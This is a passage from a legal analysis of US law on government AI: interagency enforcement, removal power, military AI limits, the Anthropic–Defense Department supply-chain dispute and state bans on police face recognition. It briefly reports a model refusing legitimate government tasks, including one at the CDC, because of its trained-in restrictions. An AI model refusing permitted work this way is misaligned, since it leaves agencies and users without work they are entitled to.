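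A training licence law would therefore need to be explicit on several points, including licences and fines. If it said only that the Defense Department must meet federal safety standards, the department could cite *Hancock* to argue that it did not need a licence. If the law required a licence but did not mention fines, the department could cite the Ohio case to contest them. Both rulings involved states regulating the federal government, so a court might be less strict when the regulator is a federal department. But government lawyers have also demanded clear wording in disputes between federal agencies, and most of those disputes never reach court.

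Pollution law deals with military objections more carefully than a blanket exemption would. Under the Clean Air Act and the hazardous waste law, the president can exempt a federal facility if this is in the "paramount interest of the United States". The exemption usually lasts up to a year. The president must make a new finding to renew it and must report to Congress. A shortage of money doesn't justify an exemption unless the president asked for the money and Congress refused.

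Presidents have used this power for the Air Force site at Groom Lake in Nevada, often called Area 51. Former workers had sued, saying they had been exposed to toxic smoke from burning waste. In 1995 President Clinton exempted the site from having to disclose classified information under hazardous waste law, and presidents renewed the exemption year after year. The exemption made the alleged violations much harder to prove, though it did not permit the burning. A similar clause for AI would let the president clear an urgent Defense Department training run without exempting the whole department. Congress could reasonably ask that even a secret exemption leave the safety tests in place.

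### Dangerous pathogens

The closest precedent for Commerce stopping a Defense Department project comes from biosafety law. Since 2002, laboratories have had to register with the government before they work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The statute defines "person" to include federal, state and local government bodies, so army laboratories must register. In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ordered the army's main infectious disease laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to stop its work on select agents. CDC inspectors had found several failures, including problems with how the laboratory decontaminated its wastewater. The laboratory returned to full operation in March 2020.

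The CDC, a civilian health agency, halted military research for months on safety grounds, without a court case. The law did not make the CDC independent of the president, and the army could have asked the White House to intervene. Inspectors could point to specific mechanical failures, which may have helped. A Commerce official who stopped a training run because a model might become dangerous would be relying on a prediction, which the Defense Department could dispute more easily. The Agriculture Department has inspected the CDC's own select agent laboratories since 2012. If Commerce ever trained large models, Congress could similarly assign another department to inspect that work.

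The government has also paused biological research without a licensing law, by withholding money. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. The pause covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. The administration asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) halted 21 projects, then let 10 resume over the next three years.

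The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, once the health department had a process for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries of concern, and to suspend it elsewhere until they had a new policy. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its grants and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years. The order also asked officials for a plan to govern research that gets no federal money, including proposals for new laws.

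Unlike the usual controls, a funding pause works best on public institutions and has little effect on a company that pays for its own research. For AI, it would give the president some influence over the state university, which is outside the chain of command, if the university needed a federal grant for its training run. The president could also cut off money for the Defense Department's run, except where Congress had ordered the department to buy something, but Commerce would have no power of its own.

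### Whether one federal agency can fine another

In 1986 radioactive material spilled from a barrel at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to fine the air force $102,500 for failing to report the accident properly. The air force objected that it and the NRC both belong to the executive branch, so only the president could settle a dispute between them.

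The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed in *Constitutionality of Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1989). It accepted that the president must have an opportunity to review a dispute between executive agencies, but concluded that the president need not use it. If the president did nothing, the NRC could impose the fine. But the NRC has to ask the attorney general to collect an unpaid fine, and the attorney general can reduce or cancel it.

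A larger dispute followed over the Clean Air Act, which lets the EPA fine "any person" who breaks it. The EPA thought this included the Defense Department, which disagreed. The Office of Legal Counsel sided with the EPA in an opinion by its acting head, Johnsen (1997), *Administrative Assessment of Civil Penalties Against Federal Agencies*. She required a clear statement from Congress that the EPA could fine other agencies, because such fines raise difficult questions about the president's authority. She found one in a 1977 amendment that added federal agencies to the definition of "person". A House committee had also explained that the amendment was meant to let the EPA use its enforcement powers against them.

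Three years before, the same office had rejected a similar claim by the housing department because the Fair Housing Act did not expressly allow the department to bring enforcement proceedings against other agencies. The draft clause at the end of the previous section would have the same weakness, because it requires public bodies to have a licence but does not expressly allow Commerce to penalise them. Adding this sentence would fix that: "The Secretary may issue orders and assess civil penalties against a public body on the same terms as against a person."

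Commerce could not sue the Defense Department under either opinion. Federal courts decide only real disputes between opposing parties, and in the Justice Department's view two agencies under one president are not opposing parties. Johnsen therefore expected the executive branch to settle the matter internally, with the president making the final decision if necessary. A fine would still create a written finding that the Defense Department broke the law, which members of Congress could use, and it would force a senior official to decide whether to overrule the regulator.

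The TVA's coal plants show how badly enforcement can go when a government operator refuses to comply. According to the appeals court in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Whitman*, the EPA found that the TVA had carried out 14 projects at nine plants without the necessary permits and ordered it to fix the problem. The TVA refused and, unusually for a federal agency, could go to court without the attorney general. In 2003 the court held that the EPA's order had no legal effect, because the statute would have punished disobedience without a proper hearing on whether the TVA had broken the law. The TVA settled in 2011, agreeing to close 18 coal units and spend billions of dollars on pollution controls. Four states and three environmental groups joined the settlement, so the EPA did not have to rely on its own influence within the government.

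### A regulator the president can dismiss

Congress used to be able to make a regulator more independent by putting a commission in charge and letting the president remove its members only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935. Supporters of the "unitary executive" theory objected that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it.

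The Court largely adopted that theory on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), it held 6–3 that President Trump could dismiss an FTC commissioner without giving a legal cause, and it overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC makes binding rules, enforces them and brings lawsuits, all of which are executive work. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor accused the majority of unsettling more than a century of law and leaving unclear which other officials had lost their protection. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection because of the bank's distinct history.

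An AI licensing commission would almost certainly be treated like the FTC, since it would make rules for companies and enforce them. The NRC is in much the same position because its members have nearly identical statutory protection from dismissal. President Trump had already dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The Secretary of Commerce never had such protection, so the president could dismiss a secretary who refused an order to approve the Defense Department's application.

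The president still could not simply waive the law. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that the president's duty to carry out the laws lets him forbid officials to carry them out. The president could tell Commerce not to fine the Defense Department for an unlicensed training run, but the run would still be illegal unless the statute exempted it. Career officials and contractors might hesitate to take part.

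Congress can also make a quiet override harder. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests several methods that the decision appears to leave open, including rules that a commission cannot act without a minimum number of members or a supermajority vote. If the president then dismissed too many commissioners for a vote, the commission could neither issue a licence nor order a pause. A Defense Department training run that needed a licence could not lawfully begin, but one that was legal until the commission ordered it to stop, as under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, could continue.

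## Limits on how federal agencies use AI

A training licence would not control how federal agencies use AI models. Most agencies will never train a frontier model, but nearly all can buy access to one. Congress and the president can each restrict an agency's use of AI, and the company that supplies the model can do so through its contract. In 2026 all three were arguing about weapons that kill without a human decision and about mass surveillance of Americans.

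### Congress and the commander in chief

The Constitution lets Congress raise armies, provide a navy and make rules for "the land and naval Forces". It also bars the government from spending money that Congress has not appropriated. Congress can therefore refuse to fund a weapon, prohibit an agency from spending money on a particular use of AI, or make that use illegal. But the president is commander in chief, and presidents of both parties have claimed that some military decisions are theirs alone.

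Courts settle these conflicts with a test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown*, the steel mill case of 1952. The Supreme Court later adopted the test. Jackson thought the president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action. If Congress was silent, the president had only the powers in the Constitution, and the case fell into a "zone of twilight" with no certain answer. If the president acted against the will of Congress, that power was "at its lowest ebb", and the president could win only if the Constitution put the matter beyond Congress's control. President Truman lost on this last ground, because Congress had passed laws on seizing property and none of them allowed him to seize the mills.

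Presidents have seldom won in court when they acted against the will of Congress, even on military questions. In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports. President Adams ordered captains to seize ships coming from those ports too. Captain George Little followed the order, and in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court made him pay damages even so. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court stopped President Bush from trying a Guantánamo prisoner before a military commission that did not follow the rules Congress had made.

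The clearest win for a president who defied a statute was *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). The Court held that only the president can recognise foreign governments and their territory, so Congress could not make the State Department record "Israel" as the birthplace on the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem. Some decisions about military command may be protected in a similar way. Chief Justice Chase wrote in 1866 that Congress cannot interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". Congress probably could not order the army to attack a particular hill, but regulating which weapons the army may own is much closer to the powers that the Constitution gives Congress.

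### Nuclear weapons, surveillance and the 2026 bills

Congress has legislated on AI and nuclear weapons, but weakly. The defence act for fiscal 2025 declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that humans must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision contains no ban, penalty or limit on spending. It addresses how the president's decision is carried out, so it would not stop an AI system from advising the president to launch.

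Under Jackson's test, a president who automated part of the launch process would be acting against a view that Congress had expressed, but government lawyers could reply that a statement of policy is not binding. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2023 bill, would have weakened that reply by barring the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that was not under meaningful human control. A president who ignored such a ban would be in the category where Jackson considered presidential power weakest, and would have to argue that Congress has no authority over how the country launches nuclear weapons.

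Surveillance law is the best precedent for a stronger statute. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires a special court's approval for much national security wiretapping inside the United States. Congress made FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" for such surveillance and made violations a crime. After the September 11 attacks, President Bush had the National Security Agency intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without FISA warrants. The Justice Department argued that Congress had authorised this when it approved the use of force against al-Qaeda, and that any FISA ban on it would be unconstitutional.

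No court finally decided whether that was right. A federal judge in Detroit ruled against the programme in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had eavesdropped on them. The statute did eventually change what the government did, but only after five years and a leak to newspapers. The administration moved the programme under the FISA court's supervision in January 2007, about a year after the newspapers published the story.

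FISA mainly regulates how agencies collect communications, and it has far fewer rules on what they do with data they already hold or buy from commercial brokers. This gap matters more as AI improves, because a language model can read all of that data and build a profile of each person, while an analyst could read only a small part of it. The House passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not pass it.

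Several 2026 proposals would address these uses. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would bar the Defense Department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. Senator Schiff's HALO Act also covers lethal strikes and domestic surveillance. Members of Congress have offered similar limits as amendments to the annual defence act, which is the more promising route because Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than six decades and presidents rarely veto one.

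The surveillance bans would be the easier part to defend in court. Jackson wrote in *Youngstown* that the president commands the army and navy but not the country, and a president has little claim to exclusive power over how soldiers or spies watch citizens at home. A ban on autonomous weapons is also well within Congress's power to make rules for the armed forces, as long as the ban is general. It would be most vulnerable to challenge in an emergency. If fifty missiles are approaching a destroyer, nobody has time to approve each interception, and a president could argue that Congress may not leave the crew defenceless. Drafters can avoid this problem by exempting defensive systems or allowing a waiver that the department must report to Congress.

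Congress can prevent a later president from revoking a limit set by executive order by writing that limit into law, as it did with interrogation. In 2009 President Obama ordered interrogators to use only the methods in the army's field manual, and Congress wrote that limit into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2016. President Trump, who had praised waterboarding during his campaign, therefore could not bring it back by executive order when he took office in 2017.

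A spending ban is quicker to write but no easier to enforce. In 2014 President Obama released five Guantánamo prisoners in exchange for a captured American sergeant, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. Congress's auditors found that the Defense Department had spent money illegally, but no official was prosecuted.

### What the president tells agencies to do

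For ordinary government work, the main limits on AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, applies the strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or safety. This includes a model that largely decides who gets disability benefits, but not one that drafts a press release.

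Before and during a high-impact use, an agency must test the system, assess its likely effects, monitor its performance, train the staff who run it and keep a human accountable. People harmed by the system should be able to appeal to a human where appropriate. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to comply. An agency that does not follow these practices must stop using the system. This is a limited ban on deployment, because it depends on how the agency manages the system, and the agency can resume use once it complies.

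Each agency's chief AI officer enforces the rule on the agency's own use of AI. The officer can waive one or more of the required practices for a particular system after finding in writing that following them would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB and review it every year. Small pilot projects can also be exempt. The agency also decides whether a use counts as high-impact, and an agency under pressure to cut a backlog has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

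The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. OMB's rules therefore give a disability claimant more protection than someone an intelligence agency's model has flagged as a threat. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a separate framework for those systems, which was also an executive instruction. It prohibited some uses, such as removing humans from decisions to start or stop the use of nuclear weapons.

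The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every strike, though people often describe it that way. An officer who activates such a weapon in a chosen area for a chosen hour may have exercised enough judgment, even if the weapon picks the targets.

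The directive mostly adds a review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before the department starts formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before troops receive it. They check, among other things, that it has been tested realistically and that operators can understand and stop it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks under human supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need, but the weapon still needs a legal review.

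A president or a secretary can undo any of these instructions. OMB's first memorandum on AI, M-24-10, issued in March 2024, set rules much like the current ones for AI that affected rights or safety. President Trump ordered OMB to revise it within days of returning to office, and M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025. The new memorandum kept many of the old safeguards, though OMB was not required to do so. A 2020 statute requires OMB to issue guidance on AI and keep it up to date, but doesn't specify how strict that guidance must be.

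The Secretary of Defense can rewrite Directive 3000.09 in the same way. Congress requires only that the secretary notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change, under the defence act for fiscal 2024, and report each year until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. A secretary could lawfully abolish the review as long as the committees were notified on time.

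### Anthropic's contract limits

Anthropic tried to impose firmer limits by contract. The Defense Department began using the company's Claude models in 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the version for national security users came with looser terms than the public one. Those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department accepted them, gave the company a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

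In autumn 2025 the department asked to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in every AI contract it signed. Officials had 180 days to do so, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

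The department objected partly on principle. Elected officials and the people they appoint answer for military decisions, and Hegseth said that no supplier would hold a veto over those decisions. The department also had practical concerns. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had told him in December that the department would have to call it in real time to get an exception. A dispute also arose over Claude's use in an overseas operation, after an Anthropic executive asked another contractor about it. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, but by then officials were wondering what would happen the next time.

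On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

Whether the act allows that depends on what the government demands. Rozenshtein distinguished between an order to drop the contract terms and an order to retrain the model. If only the terms change, the government can say that it is ordering an existing product. Anthropic could answer that Claude without restrictions would be a new product because it does not sell that to anyone. The regulations under the act let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the law somewhat favored the government on this point,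 because the act gives the president broad power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. An order to train the restrictions out of Claude would be much harder to justify. It would look more like a demand for a new product, and it might also compel speech, if a company's choices about how its model behaves are a form of expression.

The department never issued the order. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very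 close" to a deal.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts. One case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, and the other had to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The statutes are similar, but their definitions of a supply chain risk differ in important ways.

| | Section 3252 case | Section 4713 case |
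|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Early ruling | 26 March: measures blocked | 8 April: measures stay in force |
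| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

The early rulings conflicted less than they seemed to. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court agreed to hear the case quickly and was not yet deciding who was right.

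Lin decided almost everything in Anthropic's favour in August. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, not against a company openly insisting on a contract term. The department's four-page risk memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it. The government stopped pressing the point and argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do that, and that the department tests every new version before using it. She also found that Hegseth had declared less intrusive measures unavailable, though nothing in the record showed that officials had considered any.

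In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Together with the dispute over the overseas operation, this left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. The majority also held that a supplier can be a risk under the law without bad motives. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it.

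Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

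The statutory question is closer than either side suggests. "Any person" is wider than "an adversary", and extracting data can be harmful without malice, so the government has a better argument under section 4713 than it had before Lin. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, and courts often interpret such a phrase in light of the words before it. The facts are also less one-sided than Lin's account implies. Anthropic cannot reach an installed model, which addresses the fear of a remote shutdown but not the fear that the model will refuse a task because of its training. The best reply to the second fear is that testing should reveal most such refusals in advance. Also, one of the known incidents, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and the company worked with the agency to fix it.

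The courts disagreed more directly about free speech. Both accepted that Amodei's public arguments about AI were protected, so they had to decide whether the government had punished him for them. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprinted the D.C. Circuit's answer, which relied on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department still gave it a large contract. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only after he had finally refused the contract term.

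Lin viewed the events of the same weeks as retaliation. The restrictions had been in the contract for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The department wrote in its memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his announcement. The government had to show that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly, and Lin held that it had not shown this.

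Part of the explanation is that Lin was reviewing more government actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713, which covers the department's own contracts and subcontracts. Lin also reviewed the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government conceded that it had no statutory basis for Hegseth's order. An order that a defence contractor's payroll office stop using Claude is harder to explain as a contract dispute than a refusal to buy a product.

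The courts also split on due process. The D.C. Circuit thought that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough. Judge Lin held that an American company should have had that chance before it was excluded, because the department had shown no urgency and Anthropic could have corrected the department's mistakes about the technology.

Anthropic lost one claim before Lin, the one based on *Youngstown*. It argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised the president to order every agency to drop a supplier. Lin answered that Anthropic's passing references to procurement statutes and Congress's power of the purse did not show that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. A president thus has wide power to tell agencies which AI to use, but may not use that power to punish a critic.

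Neither ruling has ended the dispute. The government told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", so Lin's decision does not remove the one under section 4713, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's decision lets the Pentagon punish American companies for refusing its demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the court would probably grant it because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

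### "Any lawful use" and the difference between a contract and a law

The clause that Anthropic refused may become standard. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed contract terms that would let the government use AI products for any lawful purpose and would stop a product from refusing requests because of the supplier's policies. OpenAI had announced an agreement with the Defense Department hours after the department's break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said its contract referred to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at the time, so that the department could not loosen the contract by changing its policies.

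The government has a reasonable case for the clause. An agency cannot easily plan an operation around several suppliers' differing views of what is acceptable, and voters did not choose those suppliers. But an agency's promise to use AI only lawfully does very little to limit its use for autonomous weapons or surveillance. No statute bans autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 allows them after a review, and surveillance law does not restrict most purchased data.

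A contract term can forbid things that the law allows, and a company can write one in weeks without waiting for Congress. But the government must agree to it. The department could end its work with Anthropic and buy from a competitor, or train its own model so that no supplier could object. An act of Congress would cover every model the department used, including those it trained itself, and officials could not negotiate it away.

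A supplier also has trouble finding out whether the government is complying with the contract. Lin described the restrictions on Claude as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and the company could not see the department's prompts. Congress, by contrast, can demand documents, question officials under oath and send auditors. If a supplier discovered a breach, it could usually claim money or stop supplying new models, but courts rarely order the government to perform a contract. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract.

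Restrictions trained into a model work without the customer's cooperation, but they are cruder. A model may refuse a legitimate task, as happened at the Centers for Disease Control, and it often cannot determine whether the person in a photograph is an American or whether a human will check the target before anyone fires. The D.C. Circuit treated such restrictions as evidence of a supply chain risk, which gives suppliers a reason to avoid them in government products.

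Rozenshtein argued that Congress should settle these questions, because neither the Pentagon nor a company ought to decide alone what values military AI follows. He thought Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had already made rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance. That seems right, but Congress might also authorise a use that Anthropic considers unsafe, and the president's power to order that use would then be at its greatest under Jackson's test. Anthropic could still decline to sell, unless Congress had also made clear that the government could use the Defense Production Act to compel the sale.

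## State bans on state agencies' AI, and whether federal law can override them

Congress has set few binding limits on how federal agencies use AI, but several states and cities have restricted its use by their own agencies. State legislatures are well placed to do this because they create and fund state agencies and can abolish them. Cities are in a weaker position because they have only the powers their states give them.

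### New York's LOADinG Act

New York started with a strict rule. The New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2024), known as the LOADinG Act, covered automated decisions about benefits and anything else that materially affected a person's rights, safety or welfare. State agencies could use a system for these purposes only if a trained human reviewed its work and could overrule it. They also had to test each system for accuracy and bias before using it and at least every two years afterwards, and stop using it if a test found discriminatory results.

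Three days before the final vote, legislators added protections for state employees. Agencies could not use AI in a way that caused staff to lose jobs, hours or pay, or that transferred their duties to a machine.

The human review rules and the staff protections then had very different histories. Governor Kathy Hochul often signs a bill after agreeing with legislative leaders on later amendments, and she did this twice with the LOADinG Act. The Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act* traced the changes.

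| Law signed in | Human review and impact assessments | Ban on replacing staff with AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Required of state agencies from December 2025 | State agencies |
| February 2025 | Repealed | Kept, except for work that staff had not yet started doing |
| December 2025 | Restored in part, for every government agency in the state | Extended to school districts and public universities |
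| February 2026 | Repealed again | Extended to counties, cities, towns and villages |

The human review rules never took effect. The original oversight that remains is mostly disclosure. Agencies must list the automated tools they use for employment decisions, and the state must keep a public inventory of its AI systems. State auditors found in April 2025 that no working inventory existed. The staff protections are binding, but the latest amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) makes them expire on 1 July 2028.

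These protections also bar an agency from moving an existing duty from an employee to an AI system, even if nobody is laid off or loses pay. The Manhattan Institute, which generally favours smaller government, argues that this rules out AI where it would save the most work. That may be too pessimistic, because the ban covers only systems that could meaningfully influence the public's safety, welfare or rights. A program that helps a clerk draft letters might not be covered. The institute found no published dispute under the act, so nobody yet knows how broadly the courts will read it.

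The ban on transferring duties may also preserve some of the human review that the legislature repealed. If a caseworker decides who gets housing assistance today, the agency cannot simply give that decision to a model. But the law protects the caseworker, and an applicant who was wrongly refused has no obvious right to rely on it.

### The government rules in the Texas act

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect in January 2026, has three rules aimed at government. One requires agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, even if this is obvious. Another bars government bodies from using AI to give people a "social score" that could lead to unjustified treatment or to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting. The state could not, for example, refuse somebody a fishing licence because an AI system gave them a low score based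 on their social media posts.

The third rule forbids a government body to use AI to identify a specific person from biometric data, or from images gathered from the internet, without that person's consent. But it applies only if gathering the material would infringe a right the person already has. Its definition of biometric data also excludes data generated from photographs and video, which most police face recognition uses.

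The act excludes public universities and hospital districts from these two bans. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and the office must first give the offender 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty for a violation that cannot be fixed is between $80,000 and $200,000. Since the attorney general's office also defends state agencies in court, it may not be eager to enforce the act against them.

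The act also overrides any city "ordinance, resolution, rule, or other regulation" on the use of AI systems. That wording seems broad enough to cancel Austin's restrictions on police use of face recognition, which date from 2020. The city could argue that it was managing its own staff rather than regulating anyone. But Texas may control its cities as it likes, and the word "resolution" suggests that the legislature meant to cover internal decisions too. If so, the act replaced Austin's restrictions with a rule that hardly limits the police.

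### Police face recognition in San Francisco and Vermont

In 2019, San Francisco banned its departments from using face recognition. The San Francisco Administrative Code makes it unlawful for them to obtain or use the technology on city software or devices, or to use information that comes from it. The city soon had to make an exception for products with built-in face recognition, such as phones that unlock by scanning their owner's face. Departments may own such products if they need the other functions, cannot delete the face recognition and don't use it. The code also provides that it does not obstruct the legal powers of the district attorney and the sheriff, elected officials whose investigations California law protects from interference by the city's Board of Supervisors.

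Voters loosened the wider surveillance rules in March 2024 by approving Proposition E. Police can now try a new surveillance technology for a year before asking the board to approve a policy on it, and may then keep using it unless the board votes against the policy. Proposition E left the face recognition ban in place but removed police cameras and drones from the chapter containing the ban. The ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of that chapter, so it probably still covers a camera that recognises faces, though a police lawyer could dispute this. In July 2026 the board was due to consider a large bill that would further reduce oversight of surveillance technology, according to *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026).

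In 2020, Vermont banned every police force in the state from using face recognition until the legislature authorises it. The legislature has allowed it in narrow cases. Since 2021, officers who have an image of a suspect or victim of child sexual exploitation may search for that person's face in devices they have lawfully seized, according to MultiState's *Vermont AI Policy Overview* (2024). A separate drone law, published by the Vermont Legislature, forbids the use of face recognition on anyone except the target of the surveillance.

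### Whether police kept to the bans

The Washington Post reviewed police documents in 2024 and found that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run at least five face searches since the ban began. None produced a match. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do* reports that some requests went to a regional intelligence centre and others to the police in neighbouring Daly City. Austin's police had recorded 13 such requests.

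A police spokesman told The Washington Post that the San Francisco requests had violated the ordinance. The code excuses a department that receives a face match by accident only if the department did not ask for it, and that condition would be pointless if officers were free to ask. This weakens the argument that the requests were legal because the code bans face recognition on "City-issued" software and devices, and a Daly City computer is neither.

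Five recorded searches in about five years is very few for a large police department, so the ban probably reduced use. But the true number may be higher. "Police are using it but not saying they are using it," said Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney. New Orleans police also got around their city's limits on face recognition, and suspended the practice shortly before the Post reported it in 2025, according to The Marshall Project (2025).

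A city can bind its own officers but not the agencies they work with. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found police who believed they could still use facial recognition in some way. A ban is stronger if it covers requests to outsiders and any results they send, and requires officers to log each result they receive.

Vermont law strictly limits how police use plate-reading cameras, and police told legislators that they no longer used them. Rose (2026), in *Vermont lawmakers tried to curb license plate surveillance*, reported that since 2023 Vermont police had run more than 100 searches on a national camera network to follow people outside the state. The law was written before that network existed and did not mention it. The searches show that Vermont police were willing to use another state's cameras when the law did not rule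 it out, but not that they broke the face recognition ban.

### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped most state AI regulation for ten years. Under the bill, no state or city could have enforced a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The bill was aimed mainly at state rules for companies, but its wording raised the question of whether San Francisco could still ban its police department from using face recognition.

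An informal instruction would almost certainly have survived. A police chief who tells officers not to use a program is giving a workplace order, which few people would call a law or regulation. A statute or ordinance is harder to defend because it is certainly a law, a ban on using face recognition "limits" an AI system, and a product that San Francisco buys from a company in another state has entered interstate commerce.

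The bill's exceptions also suggest that it covered government use. One of them protected state laws that streamlined procurement to make AI easier to adopt. If the moratorium did not affect how states buy AI, Congress would have had little reason to protect only the purchasing rules that favour AI. A company selling face recognition software could have made this argument in court.

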